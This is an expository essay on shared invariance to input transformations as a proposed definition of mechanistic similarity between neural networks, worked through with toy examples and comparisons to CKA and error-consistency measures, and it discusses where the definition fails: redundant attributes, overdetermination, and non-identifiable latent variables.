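# Shared invariance to input transformations as a definition of mechanistic similarity between neural networks

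## What it means to say that two networks work in the same way

Shared invariance is a proposed test of whether two neural networks work in the same way. Two networks pass it when the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* as a definition of what they call mechanistic similarity, which they needed to study how the different solutions that training can reach relate to one another. The definition also bears on the more general, unsettled question of what two networks must have in common, beyond a good test score, before it makes sense to say that they do the same thing.

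Suppose two image classifiers each correctly name the object in 95 of every 100 test pictures. One relies on the object's shape. The other relies on the background, answering "cow" when it detects grass and "plane" when it detects open sky. This works because objects in most photo collections tend to appear against particular backgrounds, and the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures. If a picture shows a cow on a beach, the first classifier still returns "cow", but the second probably does not. Since changing the background affects only the second classifier, the two are not mechanistically similar under the proposed definition, despite their equal scores.

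### Networks, weights and representations

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, which for the first layer are the brightness values of the pixels, and computes weighted sums of them. The many adjustable multipliers in these sums are called weights. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and the results become the input to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each possible label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

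Each sum, together with its nonlinear function, is a neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. The representation of an input at a layer is the vector of all that layer's activations. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack the representations of many inputs into a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Methods for comparing representations generally start from two such tables.

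Training sets the weights. It starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels, averaged over a set of examples. A different random start (a different "seed") leads to different final weights, but usually to an equally low loss. Lubana and colleagues start from the finding that the loss of a modern network has infinitely many lowest points, all equally reachable by standard training. Training does not favour a point where the network uses shape over one where it uses background, as long as both give the right answers on the training pictures.

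### Attributes and invariance

Shape and background are attributes, which are properties of the input that a network could use to predict the label. An attribute is spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but need not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans. This gave it a reasonable score because pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others.

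A spurious attribute can carry real information. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink records a doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph does not show, so the classifier with the best possible test score would have to use it. But when a clinic uses the classifier to help make the diagnosis, nobody has drawn any ink yet. Whether an attribute is spurious therefore depends on where people will use the network, and cannot be determined from the picture alone.

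A network relies on an attribute of its input if its predictions depend on that attribute, which one can test by changing the attribute. The network is invariant to the change in a weak sense if its average loss over a set of examples stays the same, and in a strict sense if every prediction stays the same. Weak invariance doesn't guarantee strict invariance, because changes on individual examples can cancel out in the average. For example, if new backgrounds turn five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the average loss may stay the same although ten predictions have changed. The formal definition of mechanistic similarity uses the weak sense.

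### Two senses of "mechanism"

When Lubana and colleagues write that two networks use different mechanisms, they mean that one identifies the object by its shape and the other by its background. "Mechanism" in this sense, which we will call the input-level mechanism, refers to which attributes of the input a network uses.

Most people who study the insides of networks define "mechanism" differently, as the internal process by which a network's parts compute its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a mechanism as the organisation of a network's activations, and of the operations on them, that together produce some behaviour. It describes such a mechanism using a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a summary of how outputs depend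 on inputs and an account of the intermediate variables that produce this dependence.

A toy problem from Geirhos and colleagues illustrates the difference between the two senses. The task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and the stars happen to contain more white pixels. Suppose two networks both solve it by counting white pixels. The first counts them across the whole picture in one step, while the second counts each quarter separately and then adds the four totals. Moving the figure around changes neither network's answer, and enlarging the moon misleads both, so they share the same input-level mechanism. Their internal mechanisms differ because the second network has four intermediate totals that the first lacks, and setting one of them to zero would drop a quarter of the picture from the count.

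Claims about a network's internal mechanisms call for interventions inside the network. The standard example is activation patching, which overwrites an activation during a run with its value from a run on a different input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate it on a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They gave the network a recording of rain, which it classifies correctly, and replaced the output of one early module with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The prediction changed to "vacuum cleaner". The same swap worked for each of the first three modules of that type, and they conclude that these early modules are causally responsible for the vacuum-cleaner prediction. Changing only the inputs, for example by swapping the backgrounds of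 photographs, cannot produce this kind of finding.

Researchers disagree about whether the input-level sense should be called "mechanistic" at all. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word in research on interpreting networks, and the narrowest expressly excludes tests based only on inputs and outputs. The word "feature" is also ambiguous, so "attribute" is the safer word for what is in the picture. In mechanistic interpretability, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" means an internal unit of the network that one can intervene on, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. Researchers in causal representation learning start instead from underlying factors that generate the data.

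### Three ways to compare networks

One can compare two networks by measuring how closely their outputs agree on the same inputs. One can also compare their representations by checking whether a layer of one network arranges the inputs in the same way as a layer of the other. A third method is to use causal tests, such as activation patching, to check whether corresponding internal parts perform the same function.

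Shared invariance is a comparison by output, but it differs from the others in its choice of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may agree closely on a set of inputs merely because those inputs are easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences. A test of shared invariance deliberately creates such inputs by altering one attribute at a time.

Representations are harder to compare than outputs because the neurons in a hidden layer are numbered arbitrarily. The third output score means "cat" in both networks, but the third neuron of a hidden layer in one network has no particular connection with the third neuron in the other. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids this problem by comparing how each network's representations relate the inputs to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it as a score for neural networks in *Similarity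 of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and a survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), counts it among the most widely used.

CKA compares a layer from one network with a layer from the other by running the same pictures, say a thousand, through both networks. For each layer, it subtracts every neuron's average activation and then computes how alike the representations of each pair of pictures are, which gives a table of a thousand rows and a thousand columns. The CKA score measures how well the two tables agree. It is the cosine of the angle between them when each table is read as a single long vector, and it runs from 0 to 1. The score is high if both layers put cows close to horses and far from lorries, in the same proportions, even if individual neurons respond differently. Rotating all the representations of a layer together,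 or multiplying them all by one constant, does not change the score.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks with the same design, trained from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer in the same position. With CKA, it was 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression from one layer to the other and 15.1% for the best of several measures based on canonical correlation.

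So CKA is good at recognising layers that occupy the same place in two networks, but it is less clear that a high score reveals much about which attributes the networks use. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which a layer's representations vary most. In the next-to-last layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, two networks agreed on only about ten dimensions, roughly one for each class. Information about the background that accounted for little of the variation would hardly change the score, but it could decide some of the predictions. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) gives some support to this worry. One of its tests deleted directions of variation from a layer and checked whether similarity scores tracked the information a simple classifier could still extract from it. CKA did poorly.

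Comparing two networks by their outputs can give a different result from comparing them by their representations. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. But networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations.

### Where the proposal came from

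The definition grew out of work from about 2018 to 2022 on why networks with excellent test scores fail elsewhere. Experiments in 2018 showed that classifiers failed on cows standing anywhere but on grass. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues collected many such cases and called the problem shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In the same year D'Amour and colleagues argued that shortcuts in the data explain only part of the problem. If the data were the only cause, two networks from the same training procedure should fail in the same way, and often they do not. They called a procedure underspecified when it could return many networks with equally good test scores, which may behave quite differently once the data shift. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on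 the ImageNet collection of photographs, varying only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two copies typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test pictures, but on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings. Building on this work, Lubana and colleagues attributed part of the divergence to networks using different attributes, and their definition makes that explanation testable.

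If two networks ignore the same changes to the input, that seems to come close to showing that they share input-level mechanisms, though it depends on which changes were tested. Two classifiers that both ignore the background may still differ in how they respond to texture. There is more reason to doubt that the networks share internal mechanisms. Barez and colleagues observe that even two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, and shared invariance is a weaker condition than identical behaviour. A difference in invariance is easier to interpret. If a change to the input affects one network and not the other, the two do not compute the same function, so something inside them must differ.

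## The definition and the reasons given for it

Comparing two networks by their invariances requires an exact definition of what it means to change one attribute of a picture and nothing else. This is easy for data in a table, where each variable has its own column that can be overwritten, but a photograph has no separate column for an attribute such as the background. Lubana and colleagues therefore assume that every picture is generated from a list of latent variables, and they define mechanistic similarity in terms of those variables.

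### From latent variables to counterfactual pictures

Suppose m latent variables, z_1 to z_m, determine each example. In a collection of animal and aircraft photographs, z_1 might be the object's shape, z_2 the background and z_3 the lighting. A generator G turns the list z into an example. Its two parts, G_X and G_Y, produce the picture x and the label y.

Lubana and colleagues make two assumptions about this process. The first is that the latents are independent:

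P(z) = P(z_1) · P(z_2) · … · P(z_m)

Knowing the shape then gives no information about the background. Any shape can occur with any background, such as a cow on a beach, so one can set the background without adjusting anything else. If one latent influenced another, as the season influences the colour of leaves, it would be unclear whether changing the season should also change the leaves.

The second assumption is that G_X is invertible, meaning that each picture comes from exactly one list of latents, which G_X⁻¹ recovers. Without it, "this picture with a different background" might not describe a single picture. For example, a photograph of a barn looks the same whether a cow or a horse is completely hidden behind it, so two lists of latents give the same picture. Removing the barn would give a different result for each list.

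With both assumptions in place, a unit intervention A_i sets z_i to a chosen value α and leaves the other latents alone. The counterfactual input is

E(x; A_i) = G_X ∘ A_i ∘ G_X⁻¹(x)

which one reads from right to left: recover the latents of the picture, overwrite the i-th one, and generate a new picture from the result. To change several attributes at once, one puts several interventions in the middle.

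The intervention changes the image but not the label. If a plane replaces the cow in a photograph, the label is still "cow", and a network that now predicts "plane" counts as wrong. The loss therefore rises precisely when the network responds to the shape, which makes this a workable test of whether the network depends on shape, though it would be a strange test of skill.

### Invariance as unchanged loss

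Write f for the network, θ for its weights, D for the dataset and L for the loss. The network is invariant to A_i if

L(f(D; θ)) = average over α of L(f(E(D; A_i with value α); θ))

The average covers the values that z_i can take, so the result does not depend on one replacement background that happens to be easy or hard. Lubana and colleagues also describe the requirement in words, but more loosely than in their formula, saying only that the counterfactuals "do not increase" the loss. A network whose loss fell when the backgrounds changed would be invariant under this wording but not under the formula. The formula is the better definition, because a fall in loss also shows that the network was using the background.

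This is invariance in the weak sense. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines the strict version. It requires f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′, where X(z) is the input one would have seen if an attribute Z had taken the value z. D'Amour and colleagues make the same distinction between stress tests. A "shifted" evaluation transforms all the inputs and measures average performance, while a "contrastive" evaluation checks each input against its own altered copies.

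The two senses are almost equivalent for a network that makes no errors on D. Loss cannot be negative, so if the loss on the original pictures and the average loss on the altered ones are both zero, then essentially every altered picture has zero loss, and the network gives it the same correct label as before. Changes in loss can cancel out only if the network already makes some errors. Lubana and colleagues define mechanistic connectivity for minimisers, networks whose loss on the dataset is close to zero, so using the weak sense makes little difference on those pictures. It makes more difference on a test set where the network gets one picture in twenty wrong.

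Statisticians had already developed a graded form of the test for tabular data. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures a model's reliance on a variable by shuffling that variable's values across the examples and dividing the resulting loss by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, as in the equality above, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The ratio can also fall below 1, for instance when a model treats a variable as positively related to the outcome but the relationship is actually negative. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) collects a model's reliance on every variable into one vector.

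Lubana and colleagues keep less information than that. For each network they record only which interventions in a given list leave its loss unchanged, and this list of harmless interventions is the invariance set I(θ). Two networks with weights θ1 and θ2 are mechanistically similar if

I(θ1) = I(θ2)

The definition gives a yes-or-no verdict, but a trained network's loss hardly ever stays exactly the same when the input is transformed, so whoever runs the test has to decide how small a change to ignore. The invariance sets depend on that decision.

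### A worked example

An example dataset has two classes, cow and plane, in equal numbers, and two latents, shape and background. The shape determines the label. In the training pictures, every cow stands on grass and every plane is in the sky.

The background in these pictures is perfectly predictable from the shape, which seems to contradict the independence assumption. One way to reconcile the two is what Veitch and colleagues call selection, in which a condition that depends on both the attribute and the label decides which examples enter the sample. Their example is a set of film reviews that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If horror films reach that number only when they are excellent, genre will predict the rating in the sample even if it does not do so among films in general. Similarly, independence describes what the generator can produce, including cows in the sky,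 but the training set is a biased sample that leaves such pictures out.

One network might classify pictures by shape and another by background. Randomising an attribute means choosing its value independently for each picture, with both values equally likely.

| Pictures | Accuracy of shape network | Accuracy of background network |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100% | 100% |
| Background randomised | 100% | 50% |
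| Shape randomised | 50% | 100% |
| Both randomised | 50% | 50% |

The background network falls to 50% in the second row because a random background matches the label half of the time. The shape network falls to 50% in the third row for the same reason. The invariance sets are therefore

I(shape network) = {A_background}
I = {A_shape}

The sets differ, so the networks are mechanistically dissimilar. Each set contains what a network is invariant to, so the shape network's set includes the background.

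A third network might answer "cow" only when it detects both a cow's shape and grass. It also scores 100% on the training pictures. When either attribute is randomised, it still classifies all the planes correctly but only half of the cows, so its accuracy drops to 75% in both tests. Its invariance set is empty, so it is not mechanistically similar to either of the other two.

The definition uses a single invariance set for the whole dataset, although a network may depend on different attributes in different pictures, as this third network does. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, later adapted the definition to individual examples. In their version, a network uses a set of latents as its mechanism on an example if fixing those latents fixes the output, whatever values the others take. This captures a difference that the original definition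 cannot express. For a plane in the sky, fixing either the shape or the background is enough to fix the third network's output, but for a cow on grass, both must be fixed.

### Why one test per attribute might be enough

There are 2^m possible combinations of m attributes, including the empty one, so testing every combination of 20 attributes would take more than a million tests. Lubana and colleagues offer a proposition that would reduce this to m tests. According to the proposition, a network is invariant to A_i and A_j applied together if and only if it is invariant to each one separately.

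The proof takes a few lines. Let x′ = E(x; A_j) be the picture after the second intervention alone. Applying both interventions to x gives the same picture as applying A_i to x′:

G_X ∘ A_i ∘ A_j ∘ G_X⁻¹(x) = G_X ∘ A_i ∘ G_X⁻¹(x′)

This is where invertibility does its work. Generating x′ and then recovering its latents gives back exactly the latents one had, so making the two changes in one go is the same as making them one after the other. Then

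f(E(x; {A_i, A_j})) = f(E(x′; A_i)) = f(x′) = f(x)

The second equality holds because the network is invariant to A_i, and the third because it is invariant to A_j. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of interventions. For the other half of the proposition, suppose the network is invariant to A_i but not to A_j. The first two equalities still hold, but for some picture f(x′) differs from f(x), so the pair of interventions changes the prediction.

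Lubana and colleagues require "unit" interventions because more general ones can cancel each other. Suppose a network responds only to an object's rotation. One general intervention might turn the object by 30 degrees and brighten the picture, and another might turn it back by 30 degrees and blur the picture. The network responds to each intervention alone but not to both together, because the rotations cancel. Unit interventions on different latents cannot undo each other in this way.

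However, the proof establishes less than the proposition states. It uses the strict sense of invariance, which compares individual predictions, while the definition uses average loss. It also assumes that the network is invariant at x′, an image that may not be in the dataset. Finally, its second half covers only the case in which the network is invariant to one of the two interventions, so there could be counterexamples in which it is invariant to neither.

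This last gap limits how many tests the proof makes unnecessary. If a network ignores 18 of 20 attributes, then even with strict invariance everywhere, the proof settles only the combinations that include at most one of the two attributes the network responds to, or three quarters of the total. If the network ignores only 10 of the 20, the proof settles about 1%. The m tests therefore identify every attribute that matters on its own, and they show that the network also ignores combinations of the attributes it ignores individually, but they don't show how the remaining attributes work together.

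### The case for the definition

The main argument for the definition is that invariance sets predict which changes in the data will lower a network's accuracy, before anyone collects the new data. Suppose that new photographs differ from the old ones only in how often the background matches the object. If it matches in a fraction p of them, the background network's accuracy is p, whereas the shape network's accuracy is 100% for every p.

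Veitch and colleagues prove a more general result. They consider two populations that have the same causal structure and the same proportions of labels, and differ only in the non-causal association between an attribute and the label. Among all predictors that are strictly invariant to the attribute, the one with the lowest loss in the first population also has the lowest loss in the second. This holds without further conditions when the label is a cause of the input, as when a film's star rating shapes the text of the review, but it requires extra assumptions when the input is a cause of the label. The theorem covers only the best invariant predictor. Other invariant networks can do badly, such as one that answers "cow" to every input.

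Predicting the effect of a distribution shift requires knowing which attributes can vary and how they relate to the label. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) argues this particularly for cases where several attributes shift at once, and Lubana and colleagues cite it as a reason to define similarity through the data-generating process.

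The second argument is that the test relies on interventions. In the training pictures of the worked example, a network's answers match the shape and the background equally well, so no correlation can show which attribute it uses. Conditioning on the label does not solve this. Veitch and colleagues show that, where the label causes the input, the output of a strictly invariant predictor must be independent of the attribute given the label. They stress that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the worked example, even the background network meets it, because the background is always grass when the label is "cow". Only a picture that breaks the pairing, such as a cow in the sky, can distinguish the two networks.

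Two networks can have similar accuracy on ordinary test data and still ignore different changes to their input. This happens outside toy examples too. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard evaluation set. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs in which the subject and object change places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A network that ignored word order would fail on them, so here invariance is a fault. Under the definition, two networks are similar if they ignore the same changes, whether or not they should ignore them.

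Testing on shifted data is often enough to expose such differences, with no need for latent variables. But *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), which trains sets of models that perform alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere, warns that a network can also score well on shifted data by accident. A new collection of photographs usually changes many attributes at once, and a network may do well on it for reasons that will not hold in the next one. Changing one attribute at a time at least identifies which change the network tolerated.

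The remaining arguments are about convenience, which matters a good deal in practice. Shared invariance needs only inputs and outputs, so it can compare networks of any design and size. Wu and colleagues used it to study knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a large "teacher". The two may have no matching layers or neurons, but one can still check whether they respond alike to a change of background. To compare representations, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, one must first choose which transformations of a representation leave it equivalent, and they count six main groups of such transformations in the literature. Shared invariance instead requires choosing the interventions.

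For the same reason, changing a network's weights without changing its outputs does not affect whether it counts as mechanistically similar to another network. Renumbering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. Doubling the weights into a layer and halving those out of it also leaves the outputs unchanged if the neurons use the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Since the outputs are identical, so are the invariance sets. Lubana and colleagues point out that renumbering matters for ordinary training. If a network's neurons were shuffled before training, the same procedure would reach a correspondingly shuffled solution, and both starting points are equally likely. A comparison that treated the two solutions as different would report differences that come only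 from the numbering.

Work on explaining individual predictions uses a similar principle, implementation invariance, which requires that two models with the same input–output behaviour receive the same explanation. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its method satisfies this requirement. For someone interested in internal mechanisms, such a principle is a reason against the definition.

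### Why not simply count disagreements?

A simpler comparison runs both networks on the same test set and counts the examples on which their predictions differ. Lubana and colleagues call this prediction mismatch and say that their definition has the same motivation. Prediction mismatch also has the same two practical advantages, because it too uses only outputs. The case for shared invariance therefore depends on whether choosing the inputs by intervention adds enough to justify the extra work.

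The works they cite for comparisons of this kind include *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), in which Mania, Miller and colleagues measured how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong. Across all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers, the average was 0.85. It would have been 0.62 if the classifiers had made their mistakes independently.

That baseline matters because accurate networks agree a lot by chance. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, already agree in this sense on 90.5% of the examples, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) works out. A common correction, error consistency, takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that was possible beyond chance:

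κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two 95% observers agree on 95% of the examples, κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. For the shape network and the background network on their training pictures, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so κ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The two networks use entirely different attributes, but they never disagree on those pictures, so counting disagreements does not reveal the difference.

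Conversely, two networks can disagree without differing in any interesting way. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with one procedure, changing only the random seed. Their average accuracy was 94.42%. Earlier work that Jordan cites found that two such networks disagree about as often as either of them is wrong, which here would be on about 5.6% of the pictures. Most of this disagreement looks like chance. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test picture correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. If some networks relied on an attribute that the others ignored, we would expect whole groups of pictures to go right or wrong together, but Jordan found very little of that. When the test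 data came from a different distribution than the training data, however, networks from different seeds did differ in their underlying accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) defend comparing models by their mistakes in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Following an earlier argument by Geirhos and others, they hold that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can be used as a proxy for mechanisms. Their measure improves on error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by taking the models' confidence into account. It works on any benchmark, even for models that outsiders can query but not inspect. It also doesn't require anyone to specify a generator, which is a serious advantage for large language models because no one can list their latent variables. But how well shared mistakes indicate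 shared mechanisms depends on the test set. If two attributes always occur together in it, networks that use different ones may make the same mistakes, or none.

The two approaches can also be combined by comparing the networks' predictions with each other on counterfactual inputs. Lubana and colleagues introduce their idea as this kind of check, but their formal definition compares each network only with itself, before and after the input is transformed. Two networks that respond to the background in opposite ways would fail the informal check but could still pass the formal one.

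## Where the definition gives the wrong verdict on paper

The formal definition compares each network only with itself, which is one of several reasons its verdict can be wrong. Small constructed examples are the easiest way to find the others, because we know every attribute in advance and can calculate every accuracy exactly.

### Redundant attributes

In a hypothetical training set, each picture has six two-valued attributes, all of which match the label. Network f predicts the label that at least two of the first three attributes indicate, and network h does the same with the last three. Both networks are right on every picture, and they use no attributes in common.

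Randomising one attribute harms neither network, because the other two in its group still form a majority. Randomising two of f's attributes does harm f, because both take the wrong value in a quarter of the pictures and f is then wrong.

| Attributes randomised | Accuracy of f | Accuracy of h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Any one | 100% | 100% |
| 1 and 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 50% | 100% |
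| All except 1 | 75% | 50% |

Since the definition uses only single interventions, both invariance sets contain all six of them, and f and h count as mechanistically similar. Both also count as similar to a network that outputs "cow" for every picture, because the definition sets no minimum accuracy and no intervention can change the loss of a network that ignores its input.

The example also contradicts the proposition that one test per attribute is enough, because f is invariant to A_1 and to A_2 but not to both together. The proof fails where it uses f's invariance to A_1 on a picture that A_2 has already altered. In the training pictures, attributes 2 and 3 agree, so attribute 1 makes no difference. Once A_2 has flipped attribute 2, they disagree, and attribute 1 decides the prediction. The proposition still fails under the strict sense of invariance, since no single intervention changes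 any of f's predictions on the training pictures.

This example violates Lubana and colleagues' assumption that latents are independent, because its six attributes always match. If the attributes were independent and every combination of values occurred in the dataset, the altered pictures would belong to the dataset too, and the proof would work for strict invariance. Network f would then fail the single tests. With all combinations equally common, attributes 2 and 3 would disagree in half of the pictures, so randomising attribute 1 would change a quarter of f's predictions.

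I don't think this reply can save the proposition in the cases the definition is meant for. If the background is independent of everything that determines the label, it does not predict the label, and no network gains anything by using it. Shortcuts exist only where the dataset breaks this independence, as Lubana and colleagues do when they make a planted cue depend on the label. Treating the training set as a biased sample from an independent generator doesn't help, because the proof needs the mixed pictures that the sample leaves out.

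A better reply is that redundancy is rarely perfect. Suppose each attribute matches the label in 95% of the pictures, and the mismatches are independent. Network f is then right 99.3% of the time. Randomising one of its attributes lowers this to 95%, and randomising two lowers it to 72.5%. The single test now detects that f uses the attribute, but the drop is only about 4 points, compared with about 27 in the joint test. An experimenter who runs only single tests and ignores changes of less than 5 points would still record f as invariant to everything.

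### Overdetermination

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) brought it into research on interpreting neural networks, using a standard example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to shatter. Network f is a slightly more complicated case, in which any two of three attributes are enough and no single one is necessary.

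Mueller writes about the components inside networks. Researchers often look for the important ones by disabling them one at a time. If two neurons both push a third towards its maximum, disabling either has little effect, so researchers may miss both. The same reasoning applies to attributes of the input.

Mueller also discusses preemption, where one cause prevents a backup from acting. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's rock never touches the bottle, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. An image classifier could work this way by using shape when it is visible and background otherwise. Blurring the shape or randomising the background alone would not change its accuracy on the training pictures, but doing both would reduce it to chance. Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination because one can disable the known cause and then look for others. In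 the classifier, randomising the background after blurring the shape would reveal the backup.

Effects in neural networks come in degrees, so one might object that this argument depends on treating causes as all-or-nothing. Mueller answers that researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed a chosen threshold, which makes the result a yes or a no again. Invariance sets likewise reduce changes in loss to a yes or a no.

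How often overdetermination occurs in trained networks is less clear. In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller suspected that when an effect has several causes, they usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Yavuz (2026) provides some evidence in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, whose answer is "France". This often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris".

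Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common were each sufficient to change it.

But the neurons' effects were also nearly additive. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and few pairs departed noticeably from additivity. This fits Mueller's suspicion and would mean that single tests usually detect something. However, the experiment was poorly suited to finding neurons that matter only jointly, because Yavuz had selected all 12 for their measured or estimated individual effects.

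At least in theory, single tests can fail completely. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which overwriting any one of several components is enough to change the output, though none of them is necessary for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a smaller example, a network that copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. With B fixed at 0, node A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and with A fixed at 0, so does B. The two nodes are interchangeable, so preferring the simplest explanation does not decide between them. But setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which an account that mentions only B cannot explain. Setting B to 1 while the input is 0 likewise rules out the account that mentions only A.

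These results count against particular tests, not against intervention in general. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that every causal theory based on interventions must handle overdetermined causes, in brains as much as in artificial networks, and that the difficulty is practical. I agree, and the same holds for attributes of the input. Intervening on attributes jointly easily separates f from h, but the experimenter has to think of doing so.

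### The choice of latent variables

Redundancy is a problem even when everyone agrees on the list of attributes. The verdict can also depend on how one describes the same pictures.

Suppose each picture shows a patch of mixed red and green light. Let z_1 and z_2 be the amounts of red and green, each measured from its average, and assume they are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. One network computes f = sign(z_1 + z_2), so it responds to brightness. Another computes g = sign(z_1 − z_2), so it responds to tint, meaning whether red or green is stronger. The training set contains only bright reddish patches with one label and dark greenish patches with the other, so both networks classify every training example correctly.

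Instead of red and green, one could describe the patches by brightness and tint:

u = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and v = (z_1 − z_2)/√2

Brightness and tint are also independent standard normal variables. The joint density of z_1 and z_2 depends only on z_1² + z_2², which equals u² + v², so it has the same form in either description. Red and green determine brightness and tint, and vice versa. Both descriptions therefore have independent latents and an invertible generator, as the definition assumes.

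| Variable randomised | Accuracy of f (brightness) | Accuracy of g (tint) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Red, z_1 | 50% | 50% |
| Green, z_2 | 83% | 83% |
| Brightness, u | 50% | 100% |
| Tint, v | 100% | 50% |

If the latents are red and green, both invariance sets are empty, so the networks are mechanistically similar. If the latents are brightness and tint, I(f) = {A_v} and I(g) = {A_u}, so the networks are dissimilar. The networks and pictures are the same in both cases. "Dissimilar" is surely the better verdict, since the networks give opposite answers to a bright greenish patch. But red and green are also a reasonable choice of latents, since a screen produces light by combining amounts of each.

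In general, the data cannot settle which description is right. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many other sets of latents have the same distribution and produce the same data. Each new latent in these sets depends on all of the old ones. So the problem extends beyond the normal distribution, where rotating the axes makes it obvious. Lubana and colleagues take their model of the data partly from this line of research.

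An older construction explains why independence is such a weak requirement. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces it to work by Darmois in 1952, which Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised slightly in 1999. Take any two continuous quantities x_1 and x_2, such as a person's height and weight. Replace each weight by its percentile among people of the same height:

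g(ξ_1, ξ_2) = P(x_2 < ξ_2 | x_1 = ξ_1)

At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so height and the percentile can serve as independent latents. But one could equally have started from weight, or from some mixture of height and weight, and constructed a second latent independent of that.

If a network's output score varies smoothly enough, one can take the score itself as the first latent and construct the others to be independent of it. The network's invariance set then contains every unit intervention except the one on the score, no matter how many attributes the network uses in the ordinary sense.

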